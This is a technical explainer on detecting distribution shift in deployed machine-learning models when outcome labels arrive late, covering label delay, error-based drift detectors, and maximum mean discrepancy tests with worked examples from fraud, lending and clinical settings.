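# Detecting and adapting to distribution shift in deployed models when labels arrive late

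## Why late labels leave a deployed model unmonitored

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Most models that stay in use for a long time eventually encounter it. For example, customers change their habits or a hospital begins to serve a different town, while the model keeps applying patterns from its older training data. The usual safeguard is to compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes, but in much of banking, medicine and forecasting, those outcomes arrive weeks or months after the predictions. Researchers therefore look for ways to detect a shift from the inputs alone and to correct a model before the outcomes arrive.

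A predictive model takes an input, x, and predicts an outcome, y. For a card payment, x might include the amount, the merchant, the hour and the customer's recent spending, and y is whether the payment was fraudulent. The true value of y for a given input is called its label. Developers train the model on past cases whose labels they already have. They then deploy it, connecting it to live inputs and letting people or software act on its predictions. The labels for these live inputs still have to be obtained, which takes time.

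A payment company usually learns of a fraud when the cardholder notices the charge and reports it. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, puts this delay at days or weeks, compared with months to years for insurance claims and sometimes years for clinical outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a longer range for fraud, 30 to 180 days. The longer range fits better with *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), which notes that a reliable fraud label depends on an investigation that takes weeks to months, and that investigators reach only some cases.

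Labels also arrive late for diagnoses that depend on laboratory results, loans that default months after the decision to lend, and forecasts, which nobody can score until their horizon has passed (Prati and de Faria, 2026, *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*). A forecast of demand 30 days ahead therefore has a 30-day label delay. In a factory, the delay may depend on the inspector's timetable. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer, 2022) describes an expert who labels accumulated samples at infrequent intervals, so the delay varies between samples and is unknown in advance.

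Many engineers who took part in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) said that labels for live predictions arrived after unpredictable delays, which made it hard to know how well their models were currently performing or to retrain them regularly. One said, "I have no idea how well [models] actually perform on live data." Another engineer's organisation hired freelancers to label about 20 data points by hand each day.

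### What the operator knows at time t

The model receives the input x_t and returns its prediction at time t. The label y_t arrives at time t + τ, where τ (tau) is the label delay. Much of the literature calls this delay verification latency.

At time t, the operator has every input and prediction up to t, but labels only for inputs that arrived by t − τ, where τ is the label delay. Nobody can check the predictions made since then. A model that makes 300 predictions a day with a 30-day delay always has 9,000 unchecked predictions. Solozobov calls the wait for labels the "blind period". With a 30-day delay, any accuracy figure the operator sees during this period describes predictions made about a month earlier.

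*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes three cases of label delay. The delay τ is immediate if τ = 0, so that the label arrives before the next input, finite if the label arrives later, after a constant or random time, and infinite if it never arrives. Castellani and colleagues call these cases null, intermediate and extreme latency, as do Fahy and Yang (2023) in *An Evolving Population Approach to Data-Stream Classification with Extreme Verification Latency*. The definition of immediate delay varies slightly, and *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) counts a gap of one time step as immediate.

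One stream of data can mix finite and infinite delays. A bank that rejects a loan applicant never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Prati and de Faria cover the mixture with an indicator for each prediction k:

O_k(t) = 1 if k + τ_k ≤ t and A_k = 1, and O_k(t) = 0 otherwise.

Here τ_k is the delay of label k, and A_k is 1 if anyone will ever supply that label. If neither the delay nor the choice of labelled cases depends on the model or the outcome, accuracy over the verified cases is only out of date. If the model's own decisions determine which labels come back, as with loans, that accuracy can also be biased, and waiting longer does not remove the bias. Accuracy is also biased when one class takes less time to confirm than another, because the labels received so far over-represent the faster class.

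### Three kinds of shift

Write P(x, y) for the joint distribution of inputs and labels, that is, how often each combination occurs. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label given the input. P(y) is how often each label occurs, and P(x | y) is how often each input occurs among examples with a given label.

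In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a lender opens a branch near a university and receives many more applications from people in their twenties. An applicant with a given age, income and credit history is still as likely to repay as before.

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, during a flu epidemic, more of a clinic's patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as it did in the summer.

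In concept drift, P(y | x) changes. Interest rates rise, and borrowers whose application forms look exactly like last year's now default more often.

Label shift also changes P(x) and P(y | x). Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have a fever, that 5% of the others do, and that a simple model predicts flu whenever there is a fever. When 10% of patients have flu, 12.5% of all patients have a fever, and 64% of those with a fever have flu. When flu rises to 30% of patients, 27.5% have a fever, and 87% of those have flu. Both P(x) and P(y | x) have changed, although the illness itself is the same. It is therefore clearer to reserve the term "concept drift" for changes in P(y | x) that the class frequencies do not explain.

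The model's error rate also rises, from 6.5% to 9.5%, because it misses a fifth of flu cases and there are now more of them. Prati and de Faria regard an alarm in this situation as spurious, since the classifier still separates the classes as well as before. "Spurious" seems a little strong, since the clinic is making more mistakes. But the remedy is different, because the clinic needs to correct for the new frequency of flu rather than relearn its symptoms.

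The literature uses "concept drift" in several senses. Fahy and Yang apply it to any change in the inputs or in the relationship between inputs and labels, and call it virtual if only P(x) changes and real if P(y | x) changes. *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Cassales and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any change in the joint distribution, then makes the same distinction between real and virtual drift. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) defines it as a shift in the relationship between features and target. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) lists "data drift" and "concept drift" as separate challenges. A reader who compares results across papers therefore has to check which changes the experimenters made.

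### Error-based detectors

When a label arrives, the standard detectors score the matching prediction 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong, then apply a statistical test to check whether the average score has risen.

DDM (Drift Detection Method; Gama and colleagues, 2004) tracks the error rate p over the i labels received so far and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest, and with the usual settings it signals drift once the current p + s exceeds the stored p by three times the stored s. ADWIN (adaptive windowing; Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) keeps a window of recent scores, splits it at many points into an older and a newer part, and discards the older part when the two averages differ by more than would be expected by chance. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. According to *Cluster-Specific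 Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026), many regard ADWIN as the gold standard among error-based triggers.

Both need a fair number of labels from after the change. Suppose a model has had an error rate of 10% over 1,000 labels. The standard deviation is then 0.95 percentage points, and DDM signals drift when p + s passes about 12.8%. If the error rate on new cases doubles to 20%, DDM needs roughly 240 more labels to signal drift, because the 1,000 old scores dilute the new ones and the running average climbs slowly. If the error rate rises only to 15%, DDM needs roughly 700.

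This is tolerable when labels arrive immediately, but late labels stall the detector. Suppose a model makes 300 predictions a day, labels arrive 30 days late, and the detector needs 600 labels from after the change. If the data change at the start of day 1, every label that arrives in the next 30 days belongs to a prediction from before the change, so the measured error rate stays the same. Labels from after the change then arrive at 300 a day, and the detector has 600 of them at the end of day 32. By then the model has made 32 × 300 = 9,600 predictions under the new conditions. If its error rate rose from 10% to 20%, it has made about 960 extra mistakes.

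In general, with r predictions a day, a delay of τ days and m labels needed, the alarm comes after τ + m/r days and rτ + m predictions. In the example, rτ is 9,000 and m is 600, so improving the detector helps very little. A detector that needed only 300 labels would raise the alarm after 9,300 predictions instead of 9,600. Missing labels make the wait much longer. If only one prediction in ten gets a label, the alarm comes on day 50, after 15,000 predictions. Paying for fast labels helps only if the operator buys enough of them. At 20 a day, the freelancers' rate above, the 600th label comes on day 30, two days sooner than by waiting.

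A short-lived shift is more awkward still. If the new conditions last 20 days, the alarm on day 32 comes 12 days after they have ended, and an operator who retrains on the newest labels will fit the model to a situation that no longer exists. (A bank would also have to approve the retrained model before using it.)

Shortening the monitoring window does not help either. Prati and de Faria calculate how often a window contains no verified case of a given class. Without one, the operator cannot compute what share of that class the model catches. With a constant delay, only predictions older than the delay have labels. Suppose fraud makes up 1% of payments and each label arrives 9,000 predictions late. A window of 9,300 predictions then contains 300 verified payments, and the chance that none of them is fraudulent is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A window of 9,000 or fewer contains no verified payments.

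Simulations match the arithmetic. Alencar and colleagues generated streams of 100,000 cases with abrupt changes at 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000, delayed the labels by up to 10,000 cases, and repeated each run 30 times. On two of the seven streams, the median run of ADWIN had exactly four alarms, the ideal number for four changes, and the median detection delay was 10,032 cases. Nearly all of that was the label delay. Each set of conditions lasted about 20,000 cases, so the model spent about half of that time without an alarm. The much shorter delays of some other detectors in the comparison mean little because those detectors raised many false alarms. ECDD, a control-chart method, had a median delay of 13 cases on one of these streams but raised about 120 alarms for four changes.

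In another run by the same group, where the software reset the model at every alarm, accuracy fell from 81.12% with immediate labels to 66.33% with delayed ones. Late alarms probably explain only part of the drop, because a model that learns from the stream also gets its training labels late.

Castellani and colleagues studied labels that were both late and scarce. On the stream for which they report ADWIN's performance, it detected the change well only if more than a quarter of the samples were labeled and the labels arrived fewer than 200 samples late. Otherwise it missed the change or flagged it after the model had already recovered through ordinary updates.

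Label delay also hinders retraining on labels as they arrive without a detector, even though recovery through ordinary updates is an argument for that approach. In an example from *DT-GOL* (2026), a change occurs at step 5,000 and labels arrive 500 steps late. Until step 5,500, the inputs follow the new pattern but the arriving labels still belong to the old one, so a model that keeps learning from them learns the old relation. The paper calls this period the "blind adaptation zone".

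### Working with the inputs instead

The inputs arrive on time. In the example above, the operator has 300 post-change inputs by the end of day 1 and 9,000 by the end of day 30, all before the first useful label arrives.

One response is to test the inputs with a shift detector, which compares a recent set with an older one and asks whether both could have come from the same distribution, for instance by using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) considers it impractical to monitor performance when the delay is considerable, and notes that the alternatives assume a change in the features or predictions indicates a possible loss of performance. This assumption can fail in both directions. The branch near the university changes the inputs but may not reduce accuracy, while the rise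 in interest rates makes the predictions less accurate without changing the application forms. Solozobov injected artificial shifts into a public set of about 590,000 transactions. His label-free indicators caught all the covariate shifts but none of the concept drift that left P(x) unchanged, which no test on inputs alone could have caught.

The other response is to use the current inputs and any available older labels to adjust the model's parameters before it predicts on those inputs. In the example, the operator could begin this on day 1 instead of day 32. The risk is that the operator changes a model that was still accurate and does not find out for another 30 days.

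## Measuring a change in inputs with the maximum mean discrepancy

Comparing the averages of a day's inputs with last month's can miss a shift. If a lender's applicants were mostly middle-aged and are now half students and half pensioners, their average age may not change. Comparing one feature at a time can also miss a shift, because income and loan size can each keep the same distribution while the relation between them changes. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole samples, with any number of features, and gives a single number. The standard account is *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012).

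### From average similarity to a distance

If two samples come from one distribution, a point in the first should be as similar, on average, to the points of the second as to the other points of its own sample. MMD turns this idea into a number by means of a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²))

Here ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between the points and σ is the bandwidth. Identical points score 1, and the score falls to 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ, so the bandwidth sets how close two points must be to score highly.

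Let P be the distribution behind the reference window and Q the distribution behind the current window. Draw x and x′ independently from P, and y and y′ independently from Q. Then

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where E stands for the average over all possible draws. The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the last is the average similarity between them. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the total is zero.

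MMD is also a geometric distance between the mean embeddings of P and Q. The mean embedding of P, μ_P(t) = E k(x, t), is the average similarity between a location t and a draw x from P. For a sample, it is the average of bumps of width σ centered on the sample points. These functions belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, in which the inner product of the bumps at a and b is k(a, b). Expanding the squared distance ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² with that rule gives the formula above.

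The name comes from a third description, in which Gretton and colleagues define MMD as the largest gap between a function's mean under P and its mean under Q, over all functions in that space with a norm of at most 1. The function with the largest gap, called the witness function, is proportional to μ_P(t) − μ_Q(t). An operator can use it to find out what changed, because inputs have become rarer where it is positive and more common where it is negative.

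### When zero means no shift

An MMD of zero rules out a shift only with some kernels. With the kernel k(a, b) = ab, MMD² is the squared difference between the two means. Suppose the reference values are −1 or 1 with equal probability and the current values are all 0. Both means are 0, so this kernel gives an MMD of zero. A Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 has an average value of 0.568 within the reference distribution, 1 within the current one and 0.607 between them, so MMD² is 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.355. A polynomial kernel of degree two compares variances as well as means, but it gives zero for two distributions that differ only in kurtosis, roughly the weight of their tails.

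A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions share a mean embedding. With such a kernel, MMD is zero only when P = Q, and it is a metric on distributions, as *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) restates. The Gaussian kernel and the Laplace kernel, which uses the distance instead of the squared distance, are both characteristic for ordinary numerical data.

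Gretton and colleagues prove that, for data in a bounded region, P and Q are identical if their MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero. When the MMD is zero, every weighted sum of Gaussian bumps has the same mean under P and Q. Such sums can approximate any continuous function on the region with as small an error as one likes, so the function's means under P and Q must also be equal. Two distributions are identical if every bounded continuous function has the same mean under both, so P = Q.

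This guarantee applies to whole distributions, but an operator has only samples. Gretton and colleagues give an example of two different distributions, P and Q, that no test can reliably distinguish with a sample of m points. They draw m² points from P and let Q pick at random among those points. More than 60% of the time, a sample of m points from Q contains no repeats and so looks exactly like m fresh draws from P.

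### Two estimates from samples

Suppose the reference window holds m points x_i and the current window holds n points y_j. The biased estimate replaces each E with an average over all pairs, including the pairs that match a point with itself:

MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, x_j) + (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j k(y_i, y_j) − (2/(mn)) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j)

The unbiased estimate leaves the self-pairs out:

MMD²_u = (1/(m(m−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + (1/(n(n−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − (2/(mn)) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j)

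In a small example, the reference window is {0, 1}, the current window is {2, 3} and σ = 1. The two points in each window are 1 apart, so their score is 0.607. The four distances between the windows are 2, 3, 1 and 2, with scores of 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The biased estimate includes each point's score of 1 with itself, so each within-window average is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803, and the estimate is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 = 1.162. The unbiased estimate excludes these self-scores and is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.769.

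The difference of 0.39 comes entirely from the self-pairs, and such a surplus remains when nothing has shifted. Let both windows hold m independent points from the same distribution, and write κ for the mean kernel value between two independent draws. In each within-window average, m of the m² pairs score 1 and the other m(m − 1) average κ. The expected value of the whole estimate is therefore

E[MMD²_b] = 2[1/m + (1 − 1/m)κ] − 2κ = (2/m)(1 − κ)

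The next table applies this to one normally distributed feature with a standard deviation of 1. The kernel bandwidth is also 1, so κ is 0.577. The last column adds a real shift in which the mean rises by half a standard deviation, giving a true MMD² of 0.047.

| Points per window | Average MMD²_b with no shift | Average MMD²_b after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.169 | 0.216 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.089 |
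| 100 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.048 |

A fixed alarm threshold of 0.05 works poorly for both the smallest and the largest windows in the table. With five points per window, the average estimate without any shift is more than three times the threshold. With 1,000 points, the average estimate after a real shift falls just below it. Five-point windows are used in practice, as in *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (Zhao, Yang and Wang, 2026), which applies the biased estimate to samples from a steel plant.

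Switching to the unbiased estimate removes the bias but not the noise. When there is no shift, its values scatter around zero, about half of them negative, and the scatter is wide when the windows are small. The threshold therefore has to depend on the window size, the kernel and the data.

Gretton and colleagues derive one threshold that holds for any distribution. For a Gaussian kernel, two windows of m points and a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the test reports a shift when MMD_b (the square root of the biased estimate) exceeds √(2/m) × (1 + √(2 ln 20)), or about 3.45 × √(2/m). This threshold limits false alarms but is far too strict. MMD_b can never exceed √2, so the test cannot raise an alarm with fewer than 12 points per window. On one set of brain recordings with 1,000 samples in each group, the test missed a real difference in 99.7% of trials with this threshold, and in 3.3% with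 a threshold estimated by resampling the same data.

### The permutation test

The permutation test is a simple way to get a threshold from the data. It asks how large MMD² would be if the split between old and new inputs were arbitrary:

1. Pool the reference and current points, and compute MMD² for the actual split.
2. Shuffle the pool, deal m points into a mock reference window and put the rest into a mock current window.
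3. Compute MMD² for the mock windows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the b mock splits whose MMD² is at least as large as the actual one.
5. Compute p = (b + 1)/(B + 1), and report a shift if p is at or below the chosen level α, often 0.05.

With no shift, the labels "old" and "new" are exchangeable, meaning that permuting them leaves the joint distribution of the pooled sample unchanged (*Bellman Contraction under MMD*, 2026). The actual split is then one more random split, and the chance that its MMD ranks among the top 5% is at most 5%. This holds for any kernel and any distribution of inputs. The small-sample bias doesn't invalidate the test, because the random splits have it too. The argument assumes independent points and a single test, and a live stream usually violates both assumptions.

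The added 1 in step 5 counts the actual split among the possible ones. Without it, an operator who ran 199 shuffles and found none as extreme as the actual split would report a p-value of zero, which is impossible because the actual split could have come up by chance. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that the formula with the added 1 is exact when each shuffle gives a distinct value. With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

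When the windows are very small, the test can use every split instead of a random sample of them. The four points 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be split into two windows of two points in six ways. The biased MMD² is 1.162 for {0, 1} against {2, 3}, 0.567 for {0, 3} against {1, 2} and 0.220 for {0, 2} against {1, 3}. Each value occurs twice because swapping the two windows does not change it. If the actual split is {0, 1} against {2, 3}, it has the largest value, but its p-value is still 2/6, or 0.33. With two points in each window, the p-value cannot be lower than this, so the test cannot detect a shift at the usual significance level, however large the MMD is.

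With three points in each window, there are 20 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. Four points give 70 splits and a minimum of 0.029, the first below 0.05. Five points give 252 splits and a minimum of 2/252, about 0.008. An operator who wants a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 therefore cannot get it with five points in each window. Drawing thousands of random shuffles does not help, because they repeat the same 252 splits.

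Ties and steps of this kind also make the test slightly conservative, as *Locally Differentially Private Two-Sample Testing* (2025) notes for permutation tests in general. With five points a side, p moves in steps of 2/252, and its largest value not above 0.05 is 12/252, so the actual false alarm rate is at most 4.8%.

When the two windows are the same size, the biased and unbiased estimates give the same p-value. The kernel values in the pool have a fixed total, so a split with less similarity between the windows has more similarity within them, and both estimates rank the splits in the same order. The choice of estimate matters when someone interprets the estimate directly or compares it with a fixed threshold.

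Software may report a score instead of a p-value. *Distribution Shift Detection*, a manual page for Renate, a library that helps developers update models, gives an example that compares 1,000 reference photographs with 1,000 new ones. A new set without any shift scores 0.541 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a blurred copy of that set scores 1.0. If the score is one minus a p-value, as its range suggests, data without a shift will score above 0.5 about half the time, so 0.541 would not be even a weak sign of a shift.

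### Sample size and dimension

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real shift. Larger windows increase power, but slowly. Gretton and colleagues prove that the smallest detectable distance between two mean embeddings shrinks in proportion to 1/√(m + n). For small shifts in the mean, the distance between the embeddings is proportional to the shift, so detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many inputs.

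With enough inputs, an MMD test detects shifts too small to matter. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) therefore tests whether a normalised version of MMD exceeds a tolerance rather than zero. This is closer to what an operator needs, although someone still has to choose the tolerance.

Additional features can help detect a shift if they are affected by it, but they can hurt if most of them are unrelated to it. Gretton and colleagues compared pairs of normal distributions with up to 2,500 dimensions, using 250 samples from each. When the two distributions differed in variance along every dimension, performance improved as dimensions were added, because each one provided more evidence of the difference.

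A rough calculation shows how the number of features affects the sample size the test needs. Suppose the mean of one feature rises by half a standard deviation, the other features stay the same, and the bandwidth is wide enough that the test in effect compares means. The signal is 0.5² = 0.25 regardless of the number of features d, while the noise in the squared distance between the sample means is about 2√(2d)/m, where m is the number of inputs in each sample. A test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the shift half the time when 1.645 × 2√(2d)/m equals 0.25. That takes about 190 inputs in each sample for 100 features and 1,900 for 10,000 features. At 300 inputs a day, collecting enough new inputs takes less than a day with 100 features and about six days with 10,000.

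Distances also become more alike as the number of features grows. For two independent draws from a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of only 89. If σ² is also 2,000, most kernel values lie between 0.59 and 0.62, so the test has to detect any shift from these small differences.

For this reason, developers usually compute MMD on a compact summary of each input. Renate's example removes the last layer of a pretrained image network and uses the 512 numbers the remaining network outputs as features. The operator then tests for a shift in those features, so the test will miss any change in the photographs that doesn't affect them.

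### Choosing the bandwidth

In the four-point example, the unbiased MMD² changes greatly with the bandwidth σ. It is 0.769 with σ = 1, practically 0 with σ = 0.1 and 0.034 with σ = 10. It is small at σ = 0.1 because the kernel treats each point as similar only to itself, and at σ = 10 because it treats all points as similar. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* therefore warns that squared MMD values are not comparable across kernels, and compares kernels by the power of their permutation tests instead.

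Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, as a compromise between the two extremes. In the four-point example, that median is 1.5. They call the rule a heuristic and leave the best choice open. A permutation test remains valid under this rule because shuffling the sample labels doesn't change the pooled median.

Recent measurements show that the median rule has a serious weakness. In *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) took features that neural networks had computed from music, audio and images, and altered one of two samples in a known way. One alteration shifted the mean. Another rotated the data around their mean, which kept the mean and the total variance but changed which features vary together. The rotation moved the distribution at least as far as the mean shift did,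 as measured by an optimal transport distance. Each permutation test used 500 shuffles and a significance level of 0.05.

The next table gives their results for one set of music features, with 768 numbers per tune and 780 tunes on each side of the comparison. Each cell is the number of alarms in 20 runs.

| σ² as a multiple of the median squared distance | Alarms for the rotation | Alarms for the mean shift |
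|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 |

With the median rule, which closely matches the row for 1, the test detected every mean shift but only 2 of 20 rotations. With a bandwidth of about a fifth to a third of the median distance (σ² at 0.05 to 0.1 times the median squared distance), it detected every shift of both kinds. Below that range, it missed mean shifts as well.

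Radzikowski and Modrzejewski explain the pattern by expanding the Gaussian kernel for large σ:

k(x, y) ≈ 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²) + ‖x − y‖⁴/(8σ⁴)

In the formula for MMD², the 1s cancel. In the next term, the average squared distance within P is twice P's total variance, and likewise for Q. Between P and Q it is the squared difference of the means plus both total variances. The variances cancel too, and what remains is

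MMD² ≈ ‖mean of P − mean of Q‖² / σ²

Differences in how the features vary together appear only in the third term, which is smaller by another factor of σ². A wide Gaussian kernel is still characteristic, so its MMD for the rotation is above zero, but it is very small compared with the noise. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) reaches the same limit, in which the test depends only on squared straight-line distances.

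More data can make up for a poor bandwidth, but an operator with late labels may not have time to collect it. On image features, the test with the median-rule bandwidth detected the rotation in only 3 of 20 runs with 780 images in each sample, and it needed 10,000 to detect it in every run. At 300 inputs a day, collecting 10,000 takes 33 days. If labels arrive 30 days late, the first ones are already in by then, and waiting for them would have worked about as well. A narrower bandwidth needed 2,500 images, which take a little over eight days to collect.

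No single bandwidth worked everywhere, however. On image features with 780 samples in each set, the best Gaussian bandwidth detected the rotation in only 26 of 50 runs. A Laplace-type kernel that sums the absolute differences across features detected it in 20 of 20. The distance measure probably explains this result, since the same kernel with straight-line distances detected the rotation in only 5 of 20 runs.

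They also found that moving 2% of the points in the music features raised an alarm in at most 2 of 20 runs under every kernel they tried. A new type of fraud that affects 1% of payments could therefore easily go unnoticed. When duplicate records made up 8% to 10% of a sample, the narrow bandwidth raised an alarm in every run, although nothing else had changed. A logging fault that stores some requests twice could thus look like a shift, so operators should probably remove duplicates before they test.

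### Combining and learning kernels

The best kernel depends on the shift, which is not known in advance, so one option is to use several kernels at once. MMDAgg, which Schrab and colleagues published in 2023, runs a test with each of a collection of Gaussian and Laplace kernels and adjusts the thresholds to keep the overall false alarm rate at the chosen level. In the experiments of Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, it detected the rotation in at least 18 of 20 runs with each of the five sets of features. It raised 13 false alarms in 260 runs without a shift, exactly the intended 5%. It took about 16 times as long as a test with a single kernel, which seems acceptable for a test that runs once a day.

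Adding kernels indiscriminately can lower the test's power. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, combined 20 kernels on a standard artificial problem and found that some random subsets of five did better than the full set. They also paired one good kernel with each of three others. The best partner was a kernel that picked up different information, though it was somewhat weaker than the strongest of the three, whose results largely repeated those of the first kernel. The worst partner was a very different kernel with little power of its own.

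Their method, also called DUAL, therefore takes the overlap between kernels into account. It collects the MMD² values of all c kernels in a vector U, estimates how these values vary together when there is no shift, and computes

T = n² Uᵀ Σ⁻¹ U

where Σ is the matrix of those (rescaled) variances and covariances. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) had already combined kernels in this way. Two kernels that always rise and fall together then count for little more than one. DUAL goes further and tunes the kernels to make T large on one part of the data. On the other part it keeps only the components of T whose sign agrees with the first part. It had the highest power of the methods compared on all three two-sample benchmarks, one of which sets the ImageNet photographs against a later collection made to match them.

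A learned deep kernel replaces the raw inputs with features from a neural network φ, trained to bring out the difference between the two windows. A widely used form, from Liu and colleagues (2020), is

k(a, b) = [(1 − ε) g(φ(a), φ(b)) + ε] q(a, b)

where g and q are Gaussian kernels and ε is a small positive number. The factor q keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network discards information. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) uses a simpler deep test, which only compares the mean features of the two samples. That test has no such protection, and a shift that leaves the mean features unchanged escapes it.

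For training, one needs a measure of a kernel's power. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) gives an approximation that holds for large samples:

power ≈ Φ(√n × MMD²/s − c/(√n × s))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n is the size of the smaller window, s is the standard deviation of the estimate after scaling by √n, and c is the alarm threshold for n × MMD². As n grows, the first term becomes much larger than the second, so the developer trains the kernel to maximise MMD²/s. Doubling that ratio helps about as much as quadrupling n.

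The kernel must be trained and tested on different points, because a flexible network can find some difference between any two finite samples, even two from the same distribution. Developers therefore train on one part of each window and run the permutation test on the rest, which keeps the false alarm rate at its chosen level whatever the network has learned. The split leaves less data for the test, which is a problem when inputs are few. If a day brings 300 inputs, for example, an even split leaves 150 for the test. Training is also somewhat unstable. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) reports that the result is sensitive to the network's random starting values, and averages an ensemble of kernels to compensate.

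MMDAgg or a similar fixed collection of kernels is probably the better default for an operator who has no record of past shifts. It uses every input for the test and needs no training. A learned kernel makes more sense when windows contain thousands of inputs and the features are poor.

### Cost

The estimates above compare every pair of points, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the window size. With 300 inputs in each window, there are about 180,000 pairs, which is trivial. With 10,000 in each, there are about 200 million pairs, and the full table of kernel values takes up 3.2 gigabytes at eight bytes per value. The shuffles reuse the same table, but each one still has to add up its entries.

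Gretton and colleagues offer a much cheaper estimate. It takes the reference and current points two at a time, computes

h = k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁)

for each group of four, and averages the results. Each point takes part in only one group, so the cost grows in proportion to the window, and the program can discard every group after use. The price is a much noisier estimate. In their experiments the cheap version often reached a given error rate with less computing, but it needed far more data to do so.

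*B-tests* (2013) proposes a method that lies in between. It cuts the data into blocks, computes the full MMD² within each block and averages the results. With 10,000 points a side and blocks of 100, it makes 100 small comparisons and needs about a hundredth of the computation. Even moderate blocks can give much more power than groups of four. Two newer approaches approximate the kernel and then apply the permutation test. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) uses the Nyström method, which represents all points through a small subset of them. *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025) uses a limited number of random features.

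An operator waiting for labels usually has few inputs and spare computing time. At a few hundred predictions a day, the full quadratic estimate is the natural choice because it extracts the most information from each input. The approximations become useful for a payment network or a website, where 10,000 inputs may arrive within minutes.

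## Running a shift detector on a live stream

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples once. A live detector has to repeat the comparison as new inputs arrive, which takes five steps:

1. Convert each new input into a list of numbers, called its representation.
2. Add it to the current window, and keep a reference window of older inputs.
3. Compute a score for the difference between the windows, such as MMD².
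4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.
5. After an alarm, choose a new reference window and start again.

The threshold needs more care than in a single comparison, because neighbouring inputs are often related and the operator tests every day.

### Choosing a representation

For tabular data, the simplest representation is the features themselves on a common scale. If income is in dollars and age in years, the distance between two loan applications depends almost entirely on income. The operator therefore subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Both values should come from the reference window and stay fixed, because rescaling each window by its own mean and standard deviation would erase any shift in them before the test.

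For photographs and text, developers usually take features from a pretrained network, as in the Renate example. A third option is the deployed model's own outputs, such as the probability it gives to each class.

Every representation can hide some changes. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) proves that if a representation has the same distribution before and after a change, no test based on it can detect the change more often than its false alarm rate. One of Song's examples is a study that recorded which of 96 people came near each other each day. Two days can have the same number of pairs in contact even if every pair is different, so a test on the daily count would miss a complete change in who meets whom.

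Model outputs are well suited to label shift. Let C be the matrix of probabilities P(predicted class | true class). Under label shift C stays the same, so

frequencies of predicted classes = C × frequencies of true classes

If C is invertible, any change in the true frequencies changes the predicted ones. In the flu example, the share of patients for whom the model predicts flu rises from 12.5% to 27.5%, and with a large reference window, about 100 new patients are usually enough to detect the increase. But if a new kind of fraud appeared and the model scored it like ordinary payments, the outputs would barely change.

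Outputs and internal features also change whenever someone updates the model, even if the inputs stay the same. The operator then has to pass the reference window through the new model, or the update may set off the alarm.

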